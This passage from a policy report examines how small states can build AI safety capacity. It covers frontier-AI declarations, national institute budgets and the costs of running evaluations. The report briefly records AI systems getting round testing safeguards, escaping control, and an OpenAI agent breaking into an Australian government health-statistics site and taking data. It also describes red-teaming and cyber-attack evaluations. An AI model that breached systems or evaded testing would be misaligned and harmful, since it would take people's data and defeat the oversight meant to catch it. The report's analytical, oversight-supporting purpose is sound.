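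The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full, says that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It makes three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
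2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross agreed levels of capability.

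The second demand would help small states most directly, because a country without its own testing team could then get a reliable assessment of a model without first joining the Network. The demand for mandatory testing is harder to meet, because most of the companies concerned are American or Chinese and neither government signed. The Call is a political statement and creates no legal duties, even for its signatories.

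Ten of the 20 countries are small states: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and Singapore. Bahrain, Iceland, Moldova and Norway have no link to the Network, even through the EU.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed the Call, which remained open to other leaders. France, Japan and the UK moved closer in November by signing the Paris Declaration, which names the Call among the efforts it builds on. Signing the Declaration does not amount to endorsing the Call, and the Declaration does not repeat the proposal for a new international institution.

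### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that agreed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. Nine countries and nine companies signed it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Bahrain, Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone are small states. The other five countries are Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

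The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to create a public repository that could hold results, testing tools, and methods for trying to break a model's safeguards. The declaration gives the Network a role in helping countries in different regions compare and use methods and results.

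If the repository works, Sierra Leone will be able to see how two governments tested the same model and compare their findings, and so will every country that didn't sign. The results of the most sensitive tests, such as those on biological weapons, would probably stay with the governments and companies that ran them.

The signatories were more cautious about warnings. They committed to information sharing and early warning systems, and called rapid alerts essential. They want to classify incidents the same way and share timely information on serious cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. But they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it should cover, so Bahrain and Sierra Leone have no guarantee yet that anyone will warn them.

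Developers also promised to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. This wording leaves companies free to choose which evaluators get access. Anthropic could comply while still giving American testers early access and making the British institute wait.

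*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety organisation CeSIA thought the Paris Declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. CeSIA's criticism is fair, but Pax Silica is also non-binding and offers even less on testing. For a small state concerned mainly with safety, the Paris Declaration is more relevant.

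### Belonging to several groupings

Norway, Finland and Singapore signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the Call. The table shows how the small states that signed the Call or the Paris Declaration combine their commitments.

| State | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Launched it with Finland | Signed | Signatory |
| Finland | Launched it with Norway | Signed | Signatory |
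| Singapore | Signed | Not among the signatories | Founder |
| Bahrain | Signed | Signed | Endorsed the AI Opportunity Statement |
| Estonia | Signed | Not among the signatories | Observer; endorsed the AI Opportunity Statement |
| Denmark, Ireland, Latvia | Signed | Not among the signatories | Not signatories in June 2026; indirect link through the EU |
| Iceland, Moldova | Signed | Not among the signatories | Not signatories in June 2026 |
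| Sierra Leone | Not among the first signatories | Signed | Not a signatory in June 2026 |

There is no sign that the United States has penalised Norway or Finland for the Call. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, less than two months after Norway and Finland launched the Call, and neither was among them. But Singapore had also signed the Call and was among the ten, as was the UAE, so supporting mandatory testing did not disqualify a country.

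Small states can also make agreements with one larger partner at a time. Three days after the Paris meeting, Norway and the UK signed a statement of intent on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation between the UK AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway. The two would share good practice on testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The countries' cyber security agencies would be involved, and their defence AI teams would look for systems to develop together.

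Because the UK coordinates the Network, this could give Norway some of what it misses by not having a seat there. But the statement creates no rights, and cooperation depends on each country's laws and available resources. The UK also couldn't pass on confidential results from a developer or another government without their consent.

Finland has approached Canada in a similar way. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers from the two countries described each other as like-minded partners. Finland is using this agreement to work with a country that is not a fellow member of Pax Silica.

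Small states can also cooperate with their neighbours. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The region's ministers have also adopted a joint statement on its heavy reliance on a few digital providers. Seven of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries are small states. They can share staff and test models in one another's languages, but none has a frontier developer whose models the others could use.

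### Building a frontier model together

More ambitiously, countries outside the United States and China could build their own frontier models. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and computers but not enough to keep up alone. They argue that countries without frontier models must either depend on foreign systems or do without them and be weaker economically and militarily.

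Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so countries can save money by sharing the expense. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the proposal, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Partners could train a model together and then each run it on computers in their own country. Because several governments would control the model, no single one could easily cut off the others, the way the United States cut off foreign users in June 2026.

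Abecassis and colleagues estimated in November 2025 how fast the costs would grow:

| Year | One leading training run | One leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These estimates are for single projects, and a leading developer may carry out several a year. The cost of a training run also excludes researchers' pay. The estimates may also be too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

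A small state would pay only part of this. Suppose that partners with a combined economy of $25 trillion shared the costs in proportion to the size of their economies, roughly as members of the European physics laboratory CERN do. A country with a $250 billion economy would pay 1%, or about $206 million for the 2028 cluster. That is around $40 per person in a country with New Zealand's population. It would have to keep paying as the cluster became outdated.

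Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic about talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 came from or worked in a country other than the United States and China. But many of those 87 presumably work for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave. Computing power is a bigger problem. According to the blueprint, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. The EU planned to add at least 500,000 specialised chips by 2027, but it still had to build the sites for them.

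The partnership would also still need American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges in its notes, so the US government could put pressure on it through export licences. But partners would be safer from a sudden loss of access, because a model running on their own computers would keep working while they negotiated. An open-weight model could give them some of the same protection at far lower cost, though Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to restrict the release of the most capable ones.

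Helping to start such a project would be a gamble for a small state. If larger countries committed the money first, it might reasonably offer researchers, cheap electricity or a modest contribution in exchange for guaranteed use of the model. Until then, it can get more immediate value from a testing team or an agreement like Norway's with the UK.

### Chinese and UN alternatives

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, offers membership to countries that Pax Silica has not invited. It could help a poorer state with training or equipment, and China's support might matter to a government that gets little attention from Washington. But the organization has not yet shown what members receive, and a small state can use Chinese open-weight models without joining.

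Joining would also have drawbacks. American officials already worry about chips reaching China through third countries, so they might examine a member's licence applications more closely. A member would depend on China's choices much as Pax Silica members depend on America's. Lithuania's experience suggests that China, too, will use economic pressure on a small country over an unrelated dispute. For a state that wants to hedge, joining both groupings would be more balanced than joining only one, but each power might then trust it less.

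The UN is the least politically risky choice because taking part doesn't commit a country to either side. The Call's signatories also want to look there for a stronger institution. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States saw no need for global controls, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. American opposition could leave such an institution without authority over many of the leading developers.

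Finke's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that this might change if the United States and China came to see advanced AI as an unacceptable danger. Governments accepted international inspections of their nuclear facilities partly because they saw nuclear war that way, and the two countries might accept similar checks on AI for the same reason. Small states can't bring this about alone, but they can prepare common definitions and reporting rules in the meantime, as Costa Rica has proposed.

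## How small states have built AI safety capacity

Norway's agreement with the UK will be of little use unless someone in Norway can run the tests the British institute shares, or at least judge the results. Among small states, Singapore has gone furthest in building a team that can do this. Others have developed related skills, such as cyber defence or training language models, but few have a public body whose main job is to test advanced AI.

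### Singapore's S$50 million

The S$50 million (about US$39 million) usually quoted for Singapore's AI safety institute was promised before any AI safety institutes existed, and it pays for much more than the institute. In July 2021, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, and the National Research Foundation promised that sum over five years for "digital trust capabilities". According to IMDA's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021), they wanted Singapore to benefit from a fast-growing global market.

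The promise led to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* says the money came from the national research plan for the years up to 2025. The S$50 million grant began on 1 October 2022, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. If it lasts five years, it will end in September 2027 and average S$10 million a year.

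That S$10 million covers everything the centre does. The centre funds university research on trustworthy technology and helps companies turn the results into products. It also runs a sandbox, a protected setting where businesses can try out ways of sharing data, and aims to train 100 researchers. The government does not seem to have published how much of the money goes to AI safety, or how many people work on it.

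Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Ten countries and the EU had signed the Seoul statement on AI safety science the day before. Singapore could move that fast because it gave the task to a centre that already had a building, a grant and researchers. IMDA sets policy and deals with other governments, while the centre does the technical work.

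The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists six research projects as relevant to the institute. Three are at NTU, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. One aims to reduce the false statements that AI models make, and another tests image generators for bias and toxic content. A third, on checking computations when some participants are malicious, would suit a digital trust centre even without an AI safety institute. This overlap between the centre's work and the institute's makes it hard to estimate the cost of the institute alone.

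Singapore spends far more on AI in general than on AI safety. *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) reports S$120 million for applying AI to science and more than S$500 million for high-performance computing. In January 2026 the government promised over S$1 billion more for public AI research up to 2030, which is roughly S$200 million a year, or 20 times the trust centre's grant. Very little of this money is for safety testing, though the institute can recruit researchers trained with it.

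Forbes and colleagues describe Singapore's shortage of AI specialists as acute. One apprenticeship programme has produced more than 600 graduates, but the country still relies heavily on foreigners. A poorer small state that copied Singapore's institute would probably find it harder to hire staff than to raise money.

### What Singapore's institute has produced

Singapore's institute specialises in testing AI agents and in testing whether models behave safely in languages other than English. Both specialities shaped the Network's joint exercises, in which Singapore had a leading role.

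The institute has also worked separately with Japan's institute to translate local safety tests, with Canada's to study whether AI models that grade answers apply the same standard in every language, and with South Korea's to check whether agents leak confidential data while doing routine office tasks. It runs some of its tests with Moonshot, a free tool that Singapore publishes.

None of these projects needed early access to an unreleased model, and the partners divided the work. They also dealt with problems that larger English-speaking countries have less reason to study, such as how well an AI judge grades responses in Malay.

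The institute also runs workshops for neighbouring countries, along with red-teaming challenges in which participants try to make a model misbehave. It has begun to study people's emotional dependence on AI and their habit of letting it think for them. This is useful work for a small budget, but there is no public record of a developer changing a model because of the institute's findings. The British institute has stronger evidence of that kind. By late 2025, its tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had exposed dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards, according to the technology blog hey.paris.

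### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known contribution to AI safety is a research agenda. On 26 April 2025, the country gathered more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries for a one-day exchange. Many were already in Singapore for a leading machine-learning conference that week. Participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

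The result, published on 8 May, was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It divides technical research into three areas:

1. **Risk assessment** is about finding out what harm a system could do and how likely the harm is. The priorities include better measurement, early detection of dangerous abilities, and studies of how much a model helps someone who is trying to do damage.
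2. **Development** is about building systems that behave as intended. Researchers have to specify the behaviour they want, design a system that meets the specification, and check that it does.
3. **Control** is about what happens after a system is in use. It covers monitoring, ways to intervene or shut a system down, and making society more resilient to failures.

The three areas are meant to back one another up. If a risk assessment misses a dangerous ability, good design may still keep the model from using it, and monitoring may catch the cases where the design fails.

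The Consensus also identifies research that rivals have a selfish reason to share. Aircraft makers compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash hurts the whole industry. Companies and governments could likewise share methods for detecting that an AI system has escaped its operators' control, since none of them gains when a competitor's system escapes. A technique that makes a model both safer and more capable is harder to share, because it would help a rival.

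The agenda is not binding and came with no research fund. Many of the participants were already working on these subjects, so it is hard to know whether any laboratory changed its plans because of it. Its main value was diplomatic, in that American and Chinese researchers put their names to the same list when their governments agreed on little. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes Singapore as an "inclusive convenor", and the meeting supports that description. Switzerland could also have hosted it, but few other small states have good enough relations with both the United States and China.

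### Estonia's earlier speciality

Estonia shows how much a small state's speciality can grow over two decades. It proposed a cyber defence centre to NATO in 2004, the year it joined, and at first few allies were interested. In spring 2007, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries with internet traffic. The centre opened in Tallinn the following year with seven sponsoring countries. It now has almost 40 members, including some outside NATO such as Switzerland and Ireland.

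Members of the cyber defence centre in Tallinn send experts and share the running costs, so Estonia, a country of 1.4 million people, hosts specialists it could never afford alone. The centre runs Locked Shields, a large annual exercise in defending networks against live attacks. It also organised the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations. This success was partly luck, because the 2007 cyberattacks on the country persuaded allies that they needed to learn from Estonia.

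Estonia has not yet built anything comparable for AI. Its AI strategy for 2024–2026 is mainly about skills and use. According to IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), the government trains a tenth of its public employees each year and wants the whole public sector to be using AI by 2030. That plan gives it a strong reason to test the models it buys. The models' hacking ability would be the obvious thing to test first, because cyber specialists can already judge whether a model's attack would work and would only need to learn how to test AI.

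### Switzerland's public language model

Switzerland has focused on building a model. In September 2025 its two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in more than 1,000 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English, including some in Swiss German and Romansh, which has around 60,000 speakers.

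The universities have not sold the model or charged for its training, but it is possible to estimate what the computing was worth. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

If each chip performs about 300 trillion useful calculations per second, the larger version needs close to six million chip-hours. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $12 million, plus researchers' pay and the cost of failed experiments. The Swiss already had a suitable supercomputer, so they did not have to rent chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that a leading training run cost half a billion dollars that year.

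Apertus is much less capable than the frontier models of its time, so it gives Switzerland no insight into their most dangerous abilities. But it is useful for safety research because the Swiss team published its data sources and code along with the weights, while most open-weight models come without their training data. A researcher who finds that Apertus gives dangerous advice in German can look for the text it learned from. The project also taught people how a large model is made, and a testing team could hire them.

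Switzerland's two federal universities run a joint AI institute, which has CHF 20 million from their governing board for 2025–2028. The money funds research on far more than safety. Switzerland has no published budget for a body that tests models developed by others.

Norway, which has 5.6 million people, has placed AI Norway inside its existing digitalisation agency. The larger sums go to universities. In 2023 the government promised at least a billion kroner, about $100 million, for AI research over five years. In 2025 the national research council chose six centres to receive it, including one that studies trustworthy AI. AI Norway's agreement with the British institute is too recent to have produced joint results.

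### Australia's late start

Australia has about 28 million people, so it is not a small state, but its experience is useful because its internal papers are public. It signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and attended the Network's first meeting that November as a founding member. It announced its own AI safety institute on 25 November 2025. By then, Australian evaluators had run models in the Network's third joint exercise. A government can evidently contribute to such tests without an institute if it has a few capable people.

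The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) describes the institute as a branch of the department with four teams. One team watches for new risks, another tests models, and the other two advise government agencies and keep in touch with regulators. The institute has no legal powers and does not advise the public, which is the job of another government body, the National AI Centre.

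Officials expected recruiting staff and buying computer systems to take several months and to slow down over the summer holidays. They planned to have in-house testing ready by 30 April 2026, five months after the announcement. Singapore took a single day, but it was renaming a centre that it had spent the previous two years building.

The department received a modest A$29.8 million for the institute over four years, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that only A$3.5 million was for the first financial year, which leaves an average of about A$8.8 million for each of the next three. The permanent funding is slightly lower than that average, even before inflation.

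By mid-2026 the institute was operating. Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in the speech *AI Safety Forum* that it had begun testing frontier models with partners in its first month and had hired former staff of the British institute and Google DeepMind. Two Australian research bodies were helping it with specific projects. One studies what goes wrong when many companies' AI agents interact, and the other studies how people can supervise very capable systems. In May the institute signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share test methods, expertise and intelligence about risks.

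Those agreements may save it a good deal of time. The British institute has been refining its tests since 2023, and a new team could easily spend its first year repeating old mistakes. The minister was promoting his own government's institute, though, and had no published test results to cite.

### What the budgets amount to

The table gives the published budgets in US dollars, converted at rounded exchange rates from early 2026. The British figure is converted from the A$120 million a year that Dudley-Nicholson reports, assuming the amount is in Australian dollars.

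| Country and body | Announced funding | Per year | Per inhabitant per year | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million over five years | $7.8 million | $1.30 | All digital trust research, including the AI safety institute |
| Switzerland, universities' AI institute | CHF 20 million over four years | $6.3 million | $0.70 | General AI research; excludes the supercomputer |
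| Australia, AI Safety Institute | A$29.8 million over four years | $5.2 million | $0.20 | The institute |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | $7.3 million | $0.20 | The institute and outside research |
| Kenya | No separate budget known | – | – | – |
| United Kingdom, AI Security Institute | A$120 million a year | $84 million | $1.20 | The institute and research grants |

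Other sources suggest the British figure is about right. The ADM+S Centre's *Red warning light* compares Australia's budget with around A$460 million for the UK, which is close to 16 times as much. Australian MP Kate Chaney also used a ratio of 16 in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations. The UK has used the money to hire more than 100 technical staff.

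Singapore appears to spend as much per inhabitant as the UK, but only because its figure includes work unrelated to AI safety. Its total is still less than a tenth of the UK's. The total matters more, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the country's population. To match the UK's total, Singapore would need to spend about $14 per inhabitant each year and Estonia about $60. At the UK's rate per inhabitant, Estonia would spend $1.7 million a year, which might pay for a small team with one speciality, but not for a general institute.

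Kenya has about 57 million people and many more taxpayers than Singapore, but its average income is far lower, and AI safety competes with hospitals and schools for public money. Kenya has found a place in the Network by contributing local knowledge, for example in the fraud tasks it wrote for the third exercise.

### How small teams save money

Singapore, Norway and Australia all put their institutes inside organisations that already had managers, payrolls and security systems. This is quick and leaves more of the budget for specialists. But the host's other priorities can crowd out the new work, and a minister can close or redirect a branch of a department without asking parliament. The hey.paris blog argued that Australia should give its institute a basis in law. It cited the American institute as a warning, because the Trump administration changed that institute's name and mission in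 2025.

The other common method is to specialise. Singapore chose languages and AI agents, and Estonia chose cyber defence long before AI made it more urgent. Specialising lets a few people become good enough at something for larger partners to want their help. Local languages are an obvious choice, since Finnish researchers know more about Finnish than any American laboratory does. Denmark began collecting free Danish language resources in 2019, mainly so that companies could build better products. An evaluator could use the same collection to write safety tests.

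The drawback of specialising is that the speciality may not match the country's main risk. A team that is excellent at testing how safe models are in Icelandic can't tell whether a model would help someone attack Iceland's power grid. The team would have to get that answer from a partner or go without it.

Free software makes it cheaper to get started. Estonia's economy ministry told IMDA that small states should build on open-source work and make their own work reusable across borders. Singapore benefits too, because people it doesn't employ can improve Moonshot. But someone still has to install the tools, keep them up to date and interpret the results. UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States* (2026) says similarly of digital services in general that a government with access to technology won't necessarily adopt it.

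Neighbours can also share computing. The LUMI supercomputer in northern Finland serves a consortium of 11 European countries, including six small states: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. The EU paid about half the cost, and each country gets computing time in proportion to its own contribution. Estonian researchers can therefore use a machine that it would not have made sense for Estonia to build alone. In January 2024, Switzerland tried to extend the idea to poorer countries by launching the International Computation and AI Network to give their researchers access to supercomputers, data and expertise.

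Small states have made less progress in sharing staff. Singapore runs one-week courses for officials from other small states, and more than 25 countries had taken part by September 2024. Officials can learn what questions to ask in a week, but not how to test a model. No two small states are known to employ an AI testing team jointly, although the Nordic and Baltic countries would be well placed to try.

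### The AI Playbook for Small States

Singapore compiled much of this experience in the *AI Playbook for Small States*, which it wrote with Rwanda. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the playbook at the United Nations on 22 September 2024, according to IMDA's *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)*. Two dozen other countries contributed, including Denmark, New Zealand, Lesotho and Timor-Leste.

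IMDA asked members of the Forum of Small States what held them back and grouped the answers under four headings. The members lacked money and resources, data, and skilled people, and their domestic markets were too small for economies of scale or for a strong voice in how others develop AI. Market size is the hardest of these problems to solve at home, because it is easier for a country to train more engineers than to gain more customers.

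Most of the Playbook is about using AI, and only one of its four chapters deals with trust and safety. For testing, it recommends open-source tools and groups in which companies share what they have learned. It also suggests applying existing laws before writing new ones. New Zealand's privacy commissioner did this in 2023 by explaining how the 13 principles of the country's Privacy Act apply to AI, from collecting training data to acting on a model's answer. Such guidance requires a few good lawyers and no computing power, but it doesn't help much with frontier risks such as a model that can hack, which privacy law was never meant to cover.

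Rwanda's contribution shows how a poorer country can adapt foreign work. Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, so nurses at call centres use chatbots to decide who needs care first. Before introducing the service, a Rwandan technology centre adjusted an international framework for the responsible use of chatbots in healthcare to local conditions, instead of writing one from scratch.

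### Safety through purchasing

*Small States, Big Signals* (July 2026), a report by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), reached a similar conclusion about where small governments can have the most effect. For the report, UNDP staff held workshops and other meetings in eleven countries and territories. They found that many important decisions about AI are made in purchasing offices, supplier contracts and routine software updates, often without clear guidance for the officials involved.

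Trinidad and Tobago, with about 1.4 million people, was one of the eleven. In a September note on the country, UNDP reports that local participants saw purchasing as a way to control AI without waiting for a law. Several institutions share responsibility for overseeing AI there, which makes coordination difficult, but every ministry has to sign contracts. UNDP also warns that making an AI system accountable is much harder once officials depend on it.

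A contract could require a supplier to name the model inside its product and to give notice before replacing it. It could also require test results in the languages citizens speak, allow the government to run its own tests, and set a deadline for reporting security incidents. If a tax office in Port of Spain had held such a contract in June 2026, it would at least have known whether its software relied on Fable 5 when Anthropic switched the model off.

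Negotiating contract terms with cloud companies costs little more than the time of lawyers and a technical adviser. But small states have little bargaining power, and a large company may refuse to change its standard contract. Several governments could ask for the same terms together. Contracts also don't cover the AI that citizens choose for themselves or that criminals use against them.

UNDP drew its evidence from discussions with officials and others, and did not try to rank the countries or propose one model for all of them. Nobody has yet compared AI failures in governments that write careful contracts with failures in governments that don't. Writing careful contracts is still a sensible first step for a country that can't afford a testing team, since it has to buy the software anyway.

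### Efforts that stalled

Governments publicize new AI bodies more readily than failures, so the record of stalled efforts is thin. The best-documented case is Australia's. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI and announced an advisory body expected to help develop them. It later dropped the rules and replaced the advisory body with the AI safety institute. Mandatory rules returned to the agenda only in November 2026, so the country lost about two years.

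IMDA called the Playbook, one of the smaller efforts, a "living document" and promised to update it, but there is no sign of a second edition. The first edition predates most of the AI agents that governments now have to deal with. The grant for Singapore's Digital Trust Centre appears to run out in 2027, and the government has not said publicly what will replace it.

### Influence or only a seat

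Singapore's work has given it influence over how others test AI. The principles that the Network agreed on in San Diego include testing across different languages and cultures, which is Singapore's speciality. Other members might have included this anyway, but Singapore had spent more than a year showing them why it mattered.

Singapore's institute has had less visible success in getting access to new models. No public report places it among the bodies that tested Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 before most others could use them. Chaney argued in April 2026 that the UK got early access to Mythos because it funded its institute so well, and that Australia missed out because it didn't. This is plausible, since a developer gains more from testers who can find serious flaws. But the UK also started earlier and has close ties with the companies. Funding may be necessary for early access, but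 it isn't sufficient, since the British institute didn't get early access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

A country can also gain influence without testing AI models. Slovakia, with 5.4 million people, chaired the OECD council meeting that adopted the organisation's AI principles in 2019 and led the working group that updated them in 2024. The principles and their definition of an AI system influenced the G20's principles, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the EU's AI Act. Slovakia achieved this with diplomats and a few experts. This approach works for agreeing on definitions and broad principles, where a patient chair is valuable, but it doesn't help ministers find out whether a particular model is safe.

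Kenya is closer to having a seat with limited influence, because another institute ran and scored the tasks Kenya contributed. The hey.paris blog warned Australia about the same danger, arguing that a country must bring something its partners lack, not just a willingness to take part.

On 18 June 2026, when Australia's new institute was in its first months of work, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes health statistics and took information from it. OpenAI told the government in September, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Australia had its own institute and belonged to the Network, Pax Silica and the Five Eyes, but none of these gave it a right to hear about the breach sooner.

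On 10 November Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a separate regulator with the power to impose fines. Developers that want to operate in Australia will have to report serious incidents quickly and maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use. The plan also includes independent checks of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A state with one or two million people could pass the same law, but a developer might find it cheaper to leave than to comply.

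## What a small evaluation team costs to run

A small state that can't compel developers to test their models can still test the released versions itself. Published national budgets are a poor guide to the cost because most of them also cover other work. By the estimate below, a team of ten in a country of five million people, about the size of New Zealand or Norway, would cost roughly $2.7 million a year, or 54 cents per inhabitant. Two-thirds of that would be spent on staff.

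### One evaluation from start to finish

If Norway's welfare agency wanted an AI model to answer questions about benefits in Norwegian, it would have to decide whether to use one and, if so, which. So the evaluation team would need to find out how often each model gives wrong advice and whether the mistakes could cause someone to lose a benefit.

The team then adapts an open test. It might translate 500 general questions, write 500 more about Norwegian rules, and ask the agency's lawyers to check the answers. Free software such as Inspect can put the questions to five models. The team runs the test three times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time:

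1,000 questions × 5 models × 3 runs = 15,000 answers

Another AI model can score most of the answers, but in the Network's third joint exercise, AI judges often disagreed with human judges. Two people therefore read the same tenth of the answers, which takes them 150 hours in total at three minutes per answer. They also look for faults in the test itself, such as an ambiguous translation or software that rejects correct answers.

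Next, the team exchanges logs with another institute, which reruns part of the test. The team then publishes a report. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Network's members agree that a report should describe each evaluation separately and explain the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. The team should keep some questions secret, because a model trained on published questions can score well without being any more reliable. Canada's institute warns of this problem, known as data contamination, in advice that UK AISI summarises.

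The amounts of time in the table are illustrative. A week of staff time costs $3,500 (explained in the yearly budget below), and the people who read the answers earn $50 an hour.

| Step | Staff time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | 2 weeks | – |
| Adapt the test | 8 weeks | – |
| Run it on five models | 4 weeks | $1,200 for model use |
| Check a sample by hand | 4 weeks | $7,500 for readers |
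| Compare with another institute | 4 weeks | – |
| Write and publish the report | 4 weeks | – |
| Total | 26 weeks, or $91,000 | $8,700 |

The evaluation costs about $100,000, and the models account for only about 1% of it.

### What the models cost to run

Developers charge by the token. The $1,200 estimate is based on 2,000 tokens per answer, including the model's reasoning, and on the price of Claude Fable 5.2 for all five models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a test report from November 2026, lists that price as $40 per million output tokens, or 8 cents per answer. Less capable models can cost far less.

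Agent tests cost more because the model works through many steps with tools. In cybersecurity tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost UK AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60.

The institute's longest tasks include The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), citing the institute's paper, reports that the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 took around 10 hours, cost about $80 and completed 22 of the 32 steps. By July the institute put the cost of such attempts at about $85 each, or an estimated $46 with an open-weight model, according to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026).

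The writer Drew Breunig's early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was much higher, at $12,500 per attempt, because he priced the whole budget of 100 million tokens as output. But an agent rereads the record of its work at each step, so most of its tokens are input, and developers heavily discount text the model has already processed. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2, the model produced about one token of output for every hundred it read, and the discount on repeated text was 98%. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a similar attempt would have cost about $400.

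A full set of agent tasks can still be expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* puts the cost of running that model through ten tests at $8,708. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one pass through a long software test could cost more than $2,200. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent less than $2 per attempt in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, making 21,730 attempts with nine models for about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used eight of the same tests and put the median cost of running one agent through all eight at $800.

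The software around a model affects the bill as much as the model does. In one web-browsing test, an agent scored 40% at a cost of $1,577 while another scored 42% for $171, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Published costs can also be misleading. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that they differed from estimates based on token use by a factor of up to 11.7. A small team should therefore run a few tasks and check its own bill before committing to a full test.

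Agents are unreliable, so evaluators need to run each task more than once. The Hugging Face article describes an agent whose success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. An agency that had tested it only once would have greatly overestimated its reliability. Running every task eight times costs eight times as much as running it once.

Teams can save money by testing less. Researchers cut one well-known question-and-answer test from 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated the full score to within about 2%. The same article reports that agent tests can be cut only to between a half and a third of their size, or slightly less, before the ranking of the agents becomes unreliable. *EarlyEval* proposes saving money by stopping an attempt once its outcome is predictable. These methods suit ranking models better than safety testing, because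 a dangerous mistake that happens once in a thousand answers will probably not appear in a sample of 100.

### A yearly budget

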